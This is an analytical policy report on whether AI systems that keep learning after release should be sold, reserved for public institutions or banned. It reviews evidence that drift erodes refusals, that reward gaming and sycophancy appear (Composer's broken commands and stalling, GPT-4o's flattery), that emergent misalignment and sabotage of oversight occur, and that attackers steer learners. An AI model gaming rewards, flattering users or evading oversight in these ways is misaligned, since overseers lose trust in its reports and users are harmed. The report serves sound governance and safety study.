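# Whether high-risk AI that keeps learning should be sold, reserved for public institutions or banned

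## What continually learning AI is and the three ways to govern it

Continual learning, in artificial intelligence (AI), means lasting change in a deployed system caused by its own experience in use. Most AI products on sale do not work this way. The developer trains a model, stops the training, tests the result and releases it, and customers use the same fixed model until the next version comes out. Safety testing depends on the model staying fixed, because a test result describes only the version that was tested. A system that keeps learning becomes different from the version that passed. This difference is called drift, and it can grow without anyone deciding that it should.

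Governments have broadly three options for the riskiest systems of this kind: leave release to the market, reserve development for public or scientific institutions under central monitoring, or ban them. Which option makes sense depends a good deal on what changes when a system learns, how far the change can go and how many copies it reaches.

### Training, freezing and learning in use

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, consists of many connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network gives useful outputs. According to Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, developers make these adjustments in large blocks before deployment and then freeze the weights, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them.

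Developers freeze models partly because training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, often abruptly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers reduce it by mixing old training material with the new, but they have not solved the problem for large models. They also freeze models as a precaution, because hostile users could teach a model whatever they liked if it updated itself on every piece of feedback.

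Freezing a model also helps testers. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (May 2026) that a frozen model gives the same spread of answers to a question no matter who asks it or when, so a result from one copy holds for all users. This is no longer true when a model learns in use. Transformer reports that Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, said at Davos in January 2026 that with such models "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore."

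A coding assistant shows the difference. It proposes the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept the proposal or keeps typing to reject it. In a frozen assistant, neither response changes the model in use, and improvements arrive with the next release. GitHub, for example, has released several major updates to the model behind Copilot's edit suggestions since launching them. In a learning assistant, the acceptances and rejections themselves change the model.

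Cursor, a code editor, has run an assistant of the second sort since 2025. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives the arithmetic in simplified form. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward.) Say the developer wants the assistant to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

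0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training favours showing the suggestion at p = 0.4, where doing so gains 0.15 on average, and showing nothing at p = 0.1, where a suggestion would lose 0.15 on average. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on factors such as the size of the edit.

To turn these rewards into new weights, Cursor uses a standard result, the policy gradient theorem:

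∇J = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ].

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the suggestion, π(a | s) is the probability that the current weights give to that suggestion, R is the reward, and J is the average reward that training is meant to raise. Training shifts the weights so that, averaged over many cases, rewarded suggestions become more likely and penalised ones less likely. The average is valid only for suggestions that the current weights produced, so after a single update the old data no longer fit, and the company has to give users the new version to collect more.

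Release therefore becomes a step in training. In September 2025, one round took Cursor one and a half to two hours, on a product that handled over 400 million requests a day. Repeating this around the clock would produce 12 to 16 versions a day, so after a month, a safety test of the first version would have covered only one of several hundred. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

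The method is public. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, part of a reinforcement learning toolkit's documentation, reproduces the loop with a small change to an existing coding plugin. The plugin reports an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

### Four levels of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify systems by where the adaptation occurs. Their last level, "parameter-based", covers changes to weights and to the architecture of an AI agent (a system that takes actions with software tools).

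| Level | What changes in use | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Not applicable | GitHub Copilot's edit-suggestion model between releases |
| In-context | The text that the model has in view | Until the session ends | ChatGPT within one conversation |
| Storage-based | Files or a memory store outside the model | Across sessions | ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations |
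| Weight-based | The model's weights | Across sessions | Cursor's Tab model; Google's Titans, in research |

Suppose a programmer dislikes nested loops. The frozen assistant proposes them every time. The in-context assistant stops for the afternoon but proposes them again the next morning. A storage-based assistant writes a line in a file ("this team avoids nested loops") and reads the file at the start of each session, while the model itself stays the same. In the weight-based assistant, the model's tendency to propose nested loops has weakened, and there is no line in a file to read.

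Two of these placements are open to dispute. Pacchiardi and colleagues count in-context adaptation as continual learning, but it disappears when the session ends, so it falls outside the definition used here, which requires lasting change. Cursor's place in the bottom row is less secure. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases from providers because they are interested in learning that is continuous and autonomous. An online essay, *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, argues similarly against counting a developer that incorporates usage data into a monthly release. On a strict reading, Cursor sells a series of frozen models, each soon replaced by the next.

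For governance, the looser reading seems more useful. The content of each change comes from users' behaviour, and nobody at Cursor chooses it. A test run on Monday is a poor guide to Friday's assistant, whether or not the company released the updates in between by hand. The strict reading does capture something real, though, because each version is a separate object that the company can test or hold back.

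One system can also combine levels. According to Transformer, Titans attaches a small memory network to a large model whose weights are frozen. The small network adjusts its weights whenever it receives surprising input.

### Bounded, legible and shared updates

The level alone does not settle how risky a learner is. Three further properties of its updates matter, and they cut across the levels.

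An update is bounded if it cannot take the system beyond a set distance from the version that was tested. A coding assistant that may adjust only how often it offers suggestions is bounded, but one that may acquire any skill its users reward is not. Distance is hard to measure because a small change in a system's weights can cause a large change in its behaviour. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave open language models of several sizes access to their own weights and asked them to improve themselves. One mid-sized model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on maths problems from 47.5% to zero. In another test, the researchers replaced eight rows of a single matrix in a larger model with strong noise, and the damaged copy could solve almost nothing. A rule that limited only the number of altered weights would not have prevented that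 damage. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing for predictability instead, for instance with update rules that keep long-run behaviour forecastable or limits on how much experience a system may accumulate.

A change is legible if people can read and check it. The note about nested loops is legible because a team leader can open the file, disagree with the line and delete it. A change spread across billions of weights is illegible, and people can judge it only by its effects. Changes kept in a memory store may also be illegible, if the store holds more text than anyone has time to read or numerical records that people can't interpret.

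Updates may also stay with one copy or pass to others. If the assistant learns one programmer's habits on one machine, a mistake stays on that machine. Cursor's updates are shared, so both a bad lesson and its repair reach everyone who uses the new version. Copies can share what they learn without weight changes, through a common memory store. The online article *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* names shared memory banks and online learning as ways goals and values might spread from one copy of a language model to another. Individual updates, however, leave the regulator with as many systems to examine as there are users.

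### Where the technology stands in late 2026

At the end of 2025, Cursor was updating its Tab model many times a day and several chatbots had memory features, but no general-purpose model rewrote its own weights in everyday use. Some people expected that to change quickly. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" during 2026.

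Weight-based learning did spread over the year, mostly in specialised products. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the method from Tab to Composer, its coding agent, which reads files and runs commands for the user. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from real sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and deploys it if it finds no significant regression. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Composer learns more slowly than Tab but is far more powerful, and it has an explicit check before each release.

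Other firms sell the method as a service. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, has opened a platform to the public. Customers connect an open model to their own applications, gather data on how well it performs and have the system retrain it automatically. Inc. Russia, a business publication, lists Harvey and Rogo among Trajectory's clients, which use the platform for contract analysis and company valuation. Trajectory's founders say that people keep control of the training and that this distinguishes their product from unsupervised self-improvement.

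Noeri, which launched in November 2026 with $110 million in funding, makes a comparable promise. Its system changes the instructions and tools around a model and, when useful, the model's weights. It sends every change to a person for approval, with an explanation. Yejin Choi, one of its two founders, had warned in January about invalid safety tests. The usefulness of the approval step will depend on whether reviewers can verify anything in the explanation of a weight change, which cannot be determined from a launch announcement.

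Narrow learners have also reached factories. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec's industrial image-recognition software has a continual learning feature for production lines whose conditions change.

The better-known consumer products save information for later use. In October 2026 Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) presented models with "Active Memory", which carries details from one conversation to the next. *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (Griffin, 2026) quotes Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, on "days, weeks, months" of retained information. Both accounts describe recall, and neither claims that the weights change. Devotion AI Labs, a British-led start-up, runs a second model alongside the customer's main one. According to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink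 enterprise AI* (2026), the second model learns how an organisation works and rewrites prompts before they reach the main model, which does not learn. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers, too, largely treat continual learning as a matter of managing context, meaning the text available to the model.

Research has gone further than the products. The largest model that Fan and colleagues tested, with 27 billion parameters (roughly, weights), could read and overwrite its own weights and test the results on practice problems, while the researchers blocked all ordinary training. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 maths problems it had not seen. In the first eight sessions run with an extra check before submission, it withdrew its edit five times. Each session started again from the original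 weights, and the model's experience came from practice problems, not from work with customers. The experiment therefore shows that a model can make useful changes to itself, but not that it can accumulate lessons from its work.

Google's Nested Learning, which lets some layers of a network change quickly while others hold steady, produced HOPE, a model with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such designs were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is more hopeful. He left the company Keen in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Sequoia Capital, which led Trajectory's latest funding round, quotes him on its page for a podcast interview, *Rich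 Sutton and Khurram Javed*, as calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". No one has yet demonstrated this on a large model.

Douglas's prediction therefore looks premature. Fan and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a language model "is trained once and frozen". Noeri said much the same that month, and Tech.eu said it in December about AI models used in business. All three were presenting something new as a contrast to frozen models, but no public release contradicts them. It is harder to know what the large laboratories run internally.

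### Why developers want it

The most common complaint about frozen models is that they never get better at a particular job. Tech.eu compares them to new employees whom the firm has to instruct over and over. It also cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 80% of executives said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% saw any positive contribution to their organisation's earnings. Devotion's founders blame part of the gap on undocumented know-how that never reaches the model. That is plausible, but the survey doesn't show it, and firms may fail to profit from AI for other reasons.

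Jackson and colleagues give a more technical motive. Developers can simulate a programmer's computer well for training, but not the programmer, and learning from real users removes the need to simulate either. The measured gains were modest. Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often than the earlier version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The same team is exploring versions that adapt to a single organisation. Meta also offers consumers personalisation through its memory feature, which uses a less drastic method.

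Continual learning could also keep a model's knowledge current. A frozen model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, and updating it is expensive. Web search and document retrieval already meet much of this need without changing the weights, so this is one of the weaker arguments for weight-based learning. Research may be one of the stronger arguments. Noeri wants its system to form hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results, which requires remembering the experiments that failed. Sutton and Javed generalise the point in their big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need constant updating.

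Some in the field doubt that AI needs to learn in use. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects larger systems with longer contexts to become indistinguishable from human learners. If he is right, restricting weight-based learning would be less of a loss than its developers fear. Otherwise, companies will face strong commercial pressure to release it.

### Market release, reserved development and a ban

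Under market release, the developer decides whether to supply the system. General law applies, including liability for harm, but no authority has to approve the product first. Cursor's assistant is released this way in practice. The company decides what to reward, how often to update and which tests a new version must pass. It could switch to separate weights for each customer, or drop its tests, and customers or courts would respond afterwards if something went wrong.

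Reserved development means that only designated public or scientific institutions may build or run a class of systems. This report pairs it with central monitoring, in which one body has continuing access to the updates, tests and incidents. A national laboratory could then run the learning assistant with its own programmers, and the monitoring body could compare versions and order a return to an earlier one. A private firm could not run the learning assistant, but it might be able to sell a snapshot, a frozen copy of the laboratory's system taken at one moment, depending on how the legislator defined the class.

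A ban forbids everyone, including the national laboratory, to build or run the systems it covers. The frozen assistant would remain legal, but the status of the others would depend on the ban's wording. A ban on lasting change after release would cover both MVTec's factory software and the assistant that keeps a text file of team habits. A ban on weight changes alone would allow the text file, but it would also allow a much more capable agent that stored its new skills as notes.

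No one has a strong reason to ban Tab, a program that learns when to suggest a line of code. The example shows how the rules would work. The serious candidates for a ban are systems that are far more capable, or that have authority to act where errors are hard to undo. Composer, which can run commands, is already closer to those systems than Tab is.

The literature does not yet connect continual learning with proposals for governing AI. Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss continual learning explicitly and propose ways to test it, but they leave the link to governance for future work. Lambert comes closer to a policy view, saying he would rather not see continual learning offered to the general public, given the incentives of the companies involved. Most proposals for bans and public laboratories concern advanced AI in general, so applying them to systems that keep learning is an inference.

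The three options can be combined. A government could let companies sell systems whose updates are bounded, legible and individual, reserve more capable ones for supervised institutions, and ban those whose updates are unbounded, inscrutable and shared all at once. It could instead have an institution run the learner and let companies sell only tested snapshots of it. Customers would then get an assistant that improves every few months, roughly as GitHub's customers do now, rather than one that adapts to them overnight. A government could also start with a ban and lift it once a monitoring body exists and has shown that it can follow a system from one version to the next.

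## How learning after release can undo what was tested

A system that keeps learning after it passes its safety tests can go wrong in several ways. It may gain a dangerous ability, stop refusing harmful requests or develop bad values from whatever its job rewards. It may also revise its values by reflecting on them, pick up a fault from another copy of itself, or learn what an attacker wants to teach it.

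Researchers have had few deployed learners to study, so much of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a chosen set of examples and then frozen again. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that weight-based learning changes, so it can show what such changes can do, but not how often ordinary use would cause them, because the researchers pick the examples. The techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend, known as alignment, have a related weakness. The keynote abstract *What happens after we solve continual learning?* points out that many of them assume a single static model.

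### New dangerous abilities

An AI system that keeps learning after release may acquire an ability that its testers looked for but did not find because it did not yet exist. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose evaluators find only a limited ability to exploit known software flaws. After release, security researchers discuss such flaws with it for legitimate reasons. Six months later, CodeBot has learned more about breaking into computers than it had when it passed, although nobody attacked it.

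A system can also improve at things other than the subject it is learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that including computer code in a model's initial training improves its reasoning in ordinary language, so a developer who tracked only coding skill could miss gains elsewhere. Learning after release would also weaken the precaution of leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a system could pick up the missing material once in use.

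So far this is a theoretical argument, and the measured gains in models that learn by updating their weights are modest. Composer's edits lasted slightly longer in users' code, and the self-editing model that Fan and colleagues studied improved at maths, but neither result concerns a dangerous skill.

An agent can extend its abilities without any change to its weights by writing small programs and saving them for reuse. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive file. The second called for the same tool where it could do damage, for instance on an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight leading models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The experiment tested storage-based learning in a laboratory, and each test covered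 only two tasks. A frozen model that wrote the same program afresh might well make the same mistake, so the figure reflects careless coding as much as learning. Learning makes the mistake persist, because the agent keeps the flawed tool.

### Erosion of refusals

In the Oxford example, users sometimes object when CodeBot refuses a request, and most who object turn out to be legitimate. If updates reward user satisfaction, the model learns to comply when users object, and over thousands of conversations it becomes less likely to refuse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that no barrier separates the weights behind a model's refusals from those behind its skills. Learning a skill can therefore overwrite a refusal, and a test done before the learning began would not detect the loss.

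Shao and colleagues observed losses of this kind in models that trained themselves. In one method, Absolute Zero, a single model writes coding problems and then learns by solving them. Safety fell in every model they compared, even though they found cases where the self-generated material contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety tests every ten steps showed a gradual decline over runs of 200 training steps. The loss was more complete in an agent that used a different method to learn to operate a computer. It avoided phishing websites before the training and clicked on them afterwards.

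These models generated their own training material, so the experiment is closer to continual learning than training on a prepared data set would be. But they learned before deployment and had no users. The damage was hard to reverse. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

The team's most striking result involved no change to the model's weights. A coding agent built on a model with 480 billion parameters worked through a set of software repair problems three times, writing down strategies as it went. The researchers then asked it for harmful code while it had access to those strategies. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate at which harmful requests succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. This is a true case of learning through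 stored notes, though again in a laboratory.

Storage-based learning has a safety advantage because people can read the notes and can restore the original agent by deleting them. Instructing the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. But reading the notes might not have been enough to predict the problem, because they were strategies for repairing software, and a reviewer checking them for dangerous content would probably have approved them.

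In a similar case, a program rearranged the steps by which another agent wrote code, and the agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning arrangement looks harmless, since it produced three answers independently and combined them. Refusals fell partly because the selection step favoured detailed answers, including harmful ones.

It is not clear whether refusals usually fade or collapse. One way to study this is to take the tested weights θ, move them a distance α in some direction d, and measure how often attacks succeed:

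f(α) = S(θ + αd).

A model's "safety basin" is the connected region around its weights θ in which the attack success rate S stays below a chosen threshold. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that safety holds up to the edge of this basin and then collapses. If this happened as a model learned, a series of good test results would give little warning of a bad one. Safety declined steadily in the self-training runs, which suggests that learning doesn't always cause a sudden collapse. The paper's finding comes from changing weights artificially, and learning from users may change them along a different path.

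There is also no good estimate of how long the process takes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which agents with long-term memory diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but cautions that this figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Agents with more varied experience drifted faster in these simulations. *Agent Drift* (2026) similarly argues that behaviour can shift while the weights stay fixed, because agents reread what they earlier wrote to shared memory.

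### Values learned from the job

Before release, a company can choose training examples with safety in mind, but afterwards the examples come from the system's work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to an extra phase of training whose objective is to do well at whatever work the system is given. It draws a parallel with people, who can become less honest about how they spend their time when they are rewarded for billable hours. The company runs its release tests before this extra training has had any effect on the system.

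Jackson and colleagues report that Composer, a Cursor coding agent in daily use, learned two bad habits. It issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor's training system discarded examples with broken commands and so never penalised them. It also put off risky edits by asking users questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, the second habit would have sharply reduced how often it edited code. Cursor began counting broken commands as failures, and it changed the reward for editing after its monitoring revealed the problem.

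This is weight-based learning from real users, though whether frequent releases count is disputed. It is also evidence that continual learning could improve safety by letting developers correct faults sooner. Jackson and colleagues argue that tricks are harder to sustain in real use than in a simulation, because people with work to finish object to them and each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on users disliking the trick.

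In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. Users liked the updated model, but it flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

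OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users was also favourable. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April the sycophancy was clear, and on 28 April OpenAI began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about a day.

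OpenAI trained and released the update deliberately, so the episode was not continual learning, but it closely resembles what a system like Cursor's does because users' reactions helped determine what changed. Ratings were part of the reward, and the trial used similar measures. A system that trains on users' approval and tests each new version the same way would have this blind spot at every update. OpenAI recovered quickly partly because it could restore an intact earlier version.

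A model can learn similar lessons from stored memories. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and the ratings they had received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5, repeated actions that had been rated highly, against the interests of the people they were supposed to serve. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and the model offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. None of the models behaved unsafely without the memories. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the result shows how models use bad memories but not how often they would form them.

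A second version of the experiment let the memory build up over 100 simulated customer conversations, which is much closer to continual learning. The agent stayed safe for most of the first 60 conversations. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. In this case a person could have found the episode in the log and removed it. Telling agents to treat memories only as references again reduced unsafe responses across the tested scenarios, from 71.8% to 51.4%.

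Researchers have also built assistants that adjust their weights during use. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model shared by three simulated users, a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, all played by language models. The shared model trained after every 16 samples, using the users' replies as both scores and corrections. The student wanted to hand in homework that did not look as if an AI had written it, and the model took 11.6 sessions on average to learn to drop the telltale formatting without a reminder. The experiment measured how quickly the model learned what each user wanted, but not whether practice at disguising homework made it more deceptive in other work.

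### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting models wrote insecure code, but they also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and one asserted that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The effect therefore seems to have depended on the implied purpose of the flawed code as well as the flaws.

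A release test misses this kind of change because the training that causes it comes later, and because someone checking a coding assistant would not think to ask it about the future of humanity.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from OpenAI, reports the same effect outside code, in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. The researchers also produced the effect by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for incorrect answers. This matters for continual learning because a system like Composer also learns from rewards.

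Newer models are susceptible too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares four families of models, including GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of all four on eight open-ended questions, with 30 answers to each. The damage is uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task without the wider damage.

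Researchers disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes it to the erosion of earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that a model absorbs many characters from its initial training text and that narrow bad examples strengthen a malicious one. They found an internal feature, which they call a "toxic persona", and could increase or suppress misalignment by adjusting it. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became about as misaligned as the ordinary version when they fine-tuned it on bad examples. Erosion can't easily explain that result, because the model had no safety training to lose, but it may still account for part of the effect in commercial models.

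*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how a test can miss the change even when run after it. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He then tested whether each version would take more resources, access or influence than its tasks needed. The table compares each version with one trained only on correct advice, and gives the share of new medical questions that each version answered harmfully.

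| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in aligned answers, reasoning on (percentage points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in aligned answers, reasoning off (percentage points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

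With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers looked no different from the model trained on none. With reasoning off, the same weights gave 30 points fewer aligned answers. Readings of the model's internal state showed the change throughout. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model that keeps learning could pass a test in one mode and misbehave in the other. Averaging scores can also hide the problem. In an earlier trial, a single score averaged over seven kinds of behaviour did not move, although two of the seven shifted clearly.

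Kaplan also showed the unmodified model 100 earlier medical exchanges with harmful answers, with reasoning on, and found little or no drift. This seems to conflict with the memory experiments of Shao and colleagues, perhaps because their histories recorded success, which led the models to repeat the behaviour. Reasoning may also have masked an effect in Kaplan's trial.

These fine-tuning experiments are stand-ins for learning after release, and they use a much higher concentration of bad material than a deployed system would normally encounter. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI saw misalignment only once incorrect answers made up 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples, though the toxic-persona feature they tracked became more active at 5%. A deployed system would probably receive a lower proportion of bad examples but could keep receiving them for months, and no experiment described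 here has tested that.

Experiments on cheating are probably a better guide, because Composer did learn to exploit its reward. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, even though they scored zero on the team's main misalignment test. Kaplan cites a more worrying result from MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose model became misaligned on six evaluations after it learned to cheat. Jackson and colleagues report no wider effect in Composer, but they don't describe looking for one.

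Emergent misalignment has at least proved easy to reverse in some conditions. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code after the insecure-code training, and about 120 examples removed almost all the misalignment that their main test could detect. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. Some of the wider misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal levels by the end. A continual learner could in principle receive such corrections as soon as someone noticed a fault. But *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cautions that a method that teaches skills well during deployment may not teach alignment well.

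The same essay expresses cautious optimism about character training, which aims to give a model a stable personality and set of values. A developer might repeat a little of this training every day before returning the learner to its users. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. Under reinforcement learning, safety-trained models became less misaligned than models without safety training, but under ordinary fine-tuning there was no such difference. In the work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, further safety training on chat questions made the model look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. Top-up training would have to cover the work the system actually does.

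### Values revised by reflection

A learner might also change its values by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls one such process value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as examples of simpler and broader ones. A person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about total welfare, has done something similar. The result may be good, such as concern for animals, or terrible, such as a plan to end suffering by killing everyone who can suffer.

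*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests several triggers for changes in a model's values. A model trained to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where it can't be both, and may settle them by ranking one value above the other. It may face situations where people have no settled preferences for it to follow, or change its mind about a basic question such as whether consciousness exists. Developers may even encourage such changes. Anthropic says in its constitution for its Claude models that it hopes Claude will reach values it endorses after careful reflection.

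A frozen chatbot can reflect within a session, but only a continual learner can keep its conclusions for later sessions and build on them. Testers would struggle to reproduce this accumulation before release. They could give the system an artificial memory of the right size, but inventing months of events in which earlier decisions led to later ones would be much harder.

The essay's case rests on reasoning and analogy, and it acknowledges that several researchers disagree with its view of what triggers the process. It also leaves open whether reflection would reach a model's most general values, since an agent can question a subgoal without questioning why it follows instructions. Kaplan's results give a small reason for optimism, because a few hundred tokens of reasoning kept most of the altered behaviour out of the model's answers. However, these results are weak evidence about reflection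 on values, and replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler seemed to have roughly half the effect.

Readable memory would help more here than on most of the other routes. If a system had to write its lasting conclusions in plain language, people or monitoring software could notice an alarming one before the system acted on it. A system that remembered what it did and why could also give a fuller account of its behaviour, if it were honest.

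### Spread between copies

Shared updates are commercially attractive. In the OpenClaw-RL experiment, the assistant needed an average of 10.3 sessions to satisfy its three users when they shared one model, compared with 15.0 when each trained a separate one. But shared updates also spread bad lessons, and release tests usually examine one system at a time, before copies can influence each other.

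Copies might also pass on faults through what they write. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code to make it misaligned, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, even though nothing was visibly wrong with the numbers. This was one-off training, and nobody has shown deployed copies passing on misalignment this way. But the result weakens the case for letting copies learn from one another's output once a filter has checked the content.

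Some values may spread more readily than others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* summarises Alex Mallen's argument that a copy of an AI with long-term ambitions for influence has a motive to pass on its values that other copies lack. A shared memory could therefore fill up with the least desirable values, even if few copies began with them. This too is untested. In the nearest real case, which is only indirect evidence, some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts that recreate the same persona in other conversations.

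Plain-text memory is otherwise the safer option, but a system that keeps everything it has learned in ordinary files could start a similar agent by copying them, without having to steal the weights. According to the essay, opaque shared memories are still the greater danger, because people could at least read the files.

### Deliberate steering

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations, and shut it down within a day because users had led it to post racist and abusive messages.

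A patient attacker would be harder to notice. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine someone who asks for a long series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons, each moving the system slightly closer to answering a question it would have refused at the start. A release test can include hostile prompts, but a short test cannot reproduce months of these lessons. Ordinary filters may also miss the attack. A provider can inspect a customer's whole fine-tuning data set before training begins, but a continual learner receives its examples one by one.

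The closest measurements come from tests of which tools agents adopt. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and tested whether agents would adopt the projects as tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. When the researchers told it to check for safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time. The test stops when the agent adopts a project, but an agent that keeps its tools would carry the malicious code into later work.

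What an attacker could achieve through conversation depends partly on whether updates are shared. One person contributes very little to a Composer update, so an attacker would probably need many accounts. If each copy learns separately, an attacker may be the only person teaching it, but would corrupt only that copy. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that a small share of bad examples seldom causes broad misbehaviour that tests can detect. But Wang and colleagues at OpenAI warn against treating 25% as a safe limit, because earlier data-poisoning studies changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

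Legible updates help the defender here, because a filter can check what the system kept as well as what users showed it. Developers could also switch off learning for suspicious conversations. The chemistry lessons would still be hard to catch, because none of the conversations has to look suspicious on its own.

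## The case for market release and its limits

Supporters of market release can accept that a learning system may lose its safeguards after release and still expect companies, customers and courts to cope better than an authority that has to decide in advance. Most of their arguments concern AI in general, so applying them to systems that keep learning is an inference. Two writers, however, address continual learning directly, one in writing about competition and the other about liability.

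### Why release might be the better default

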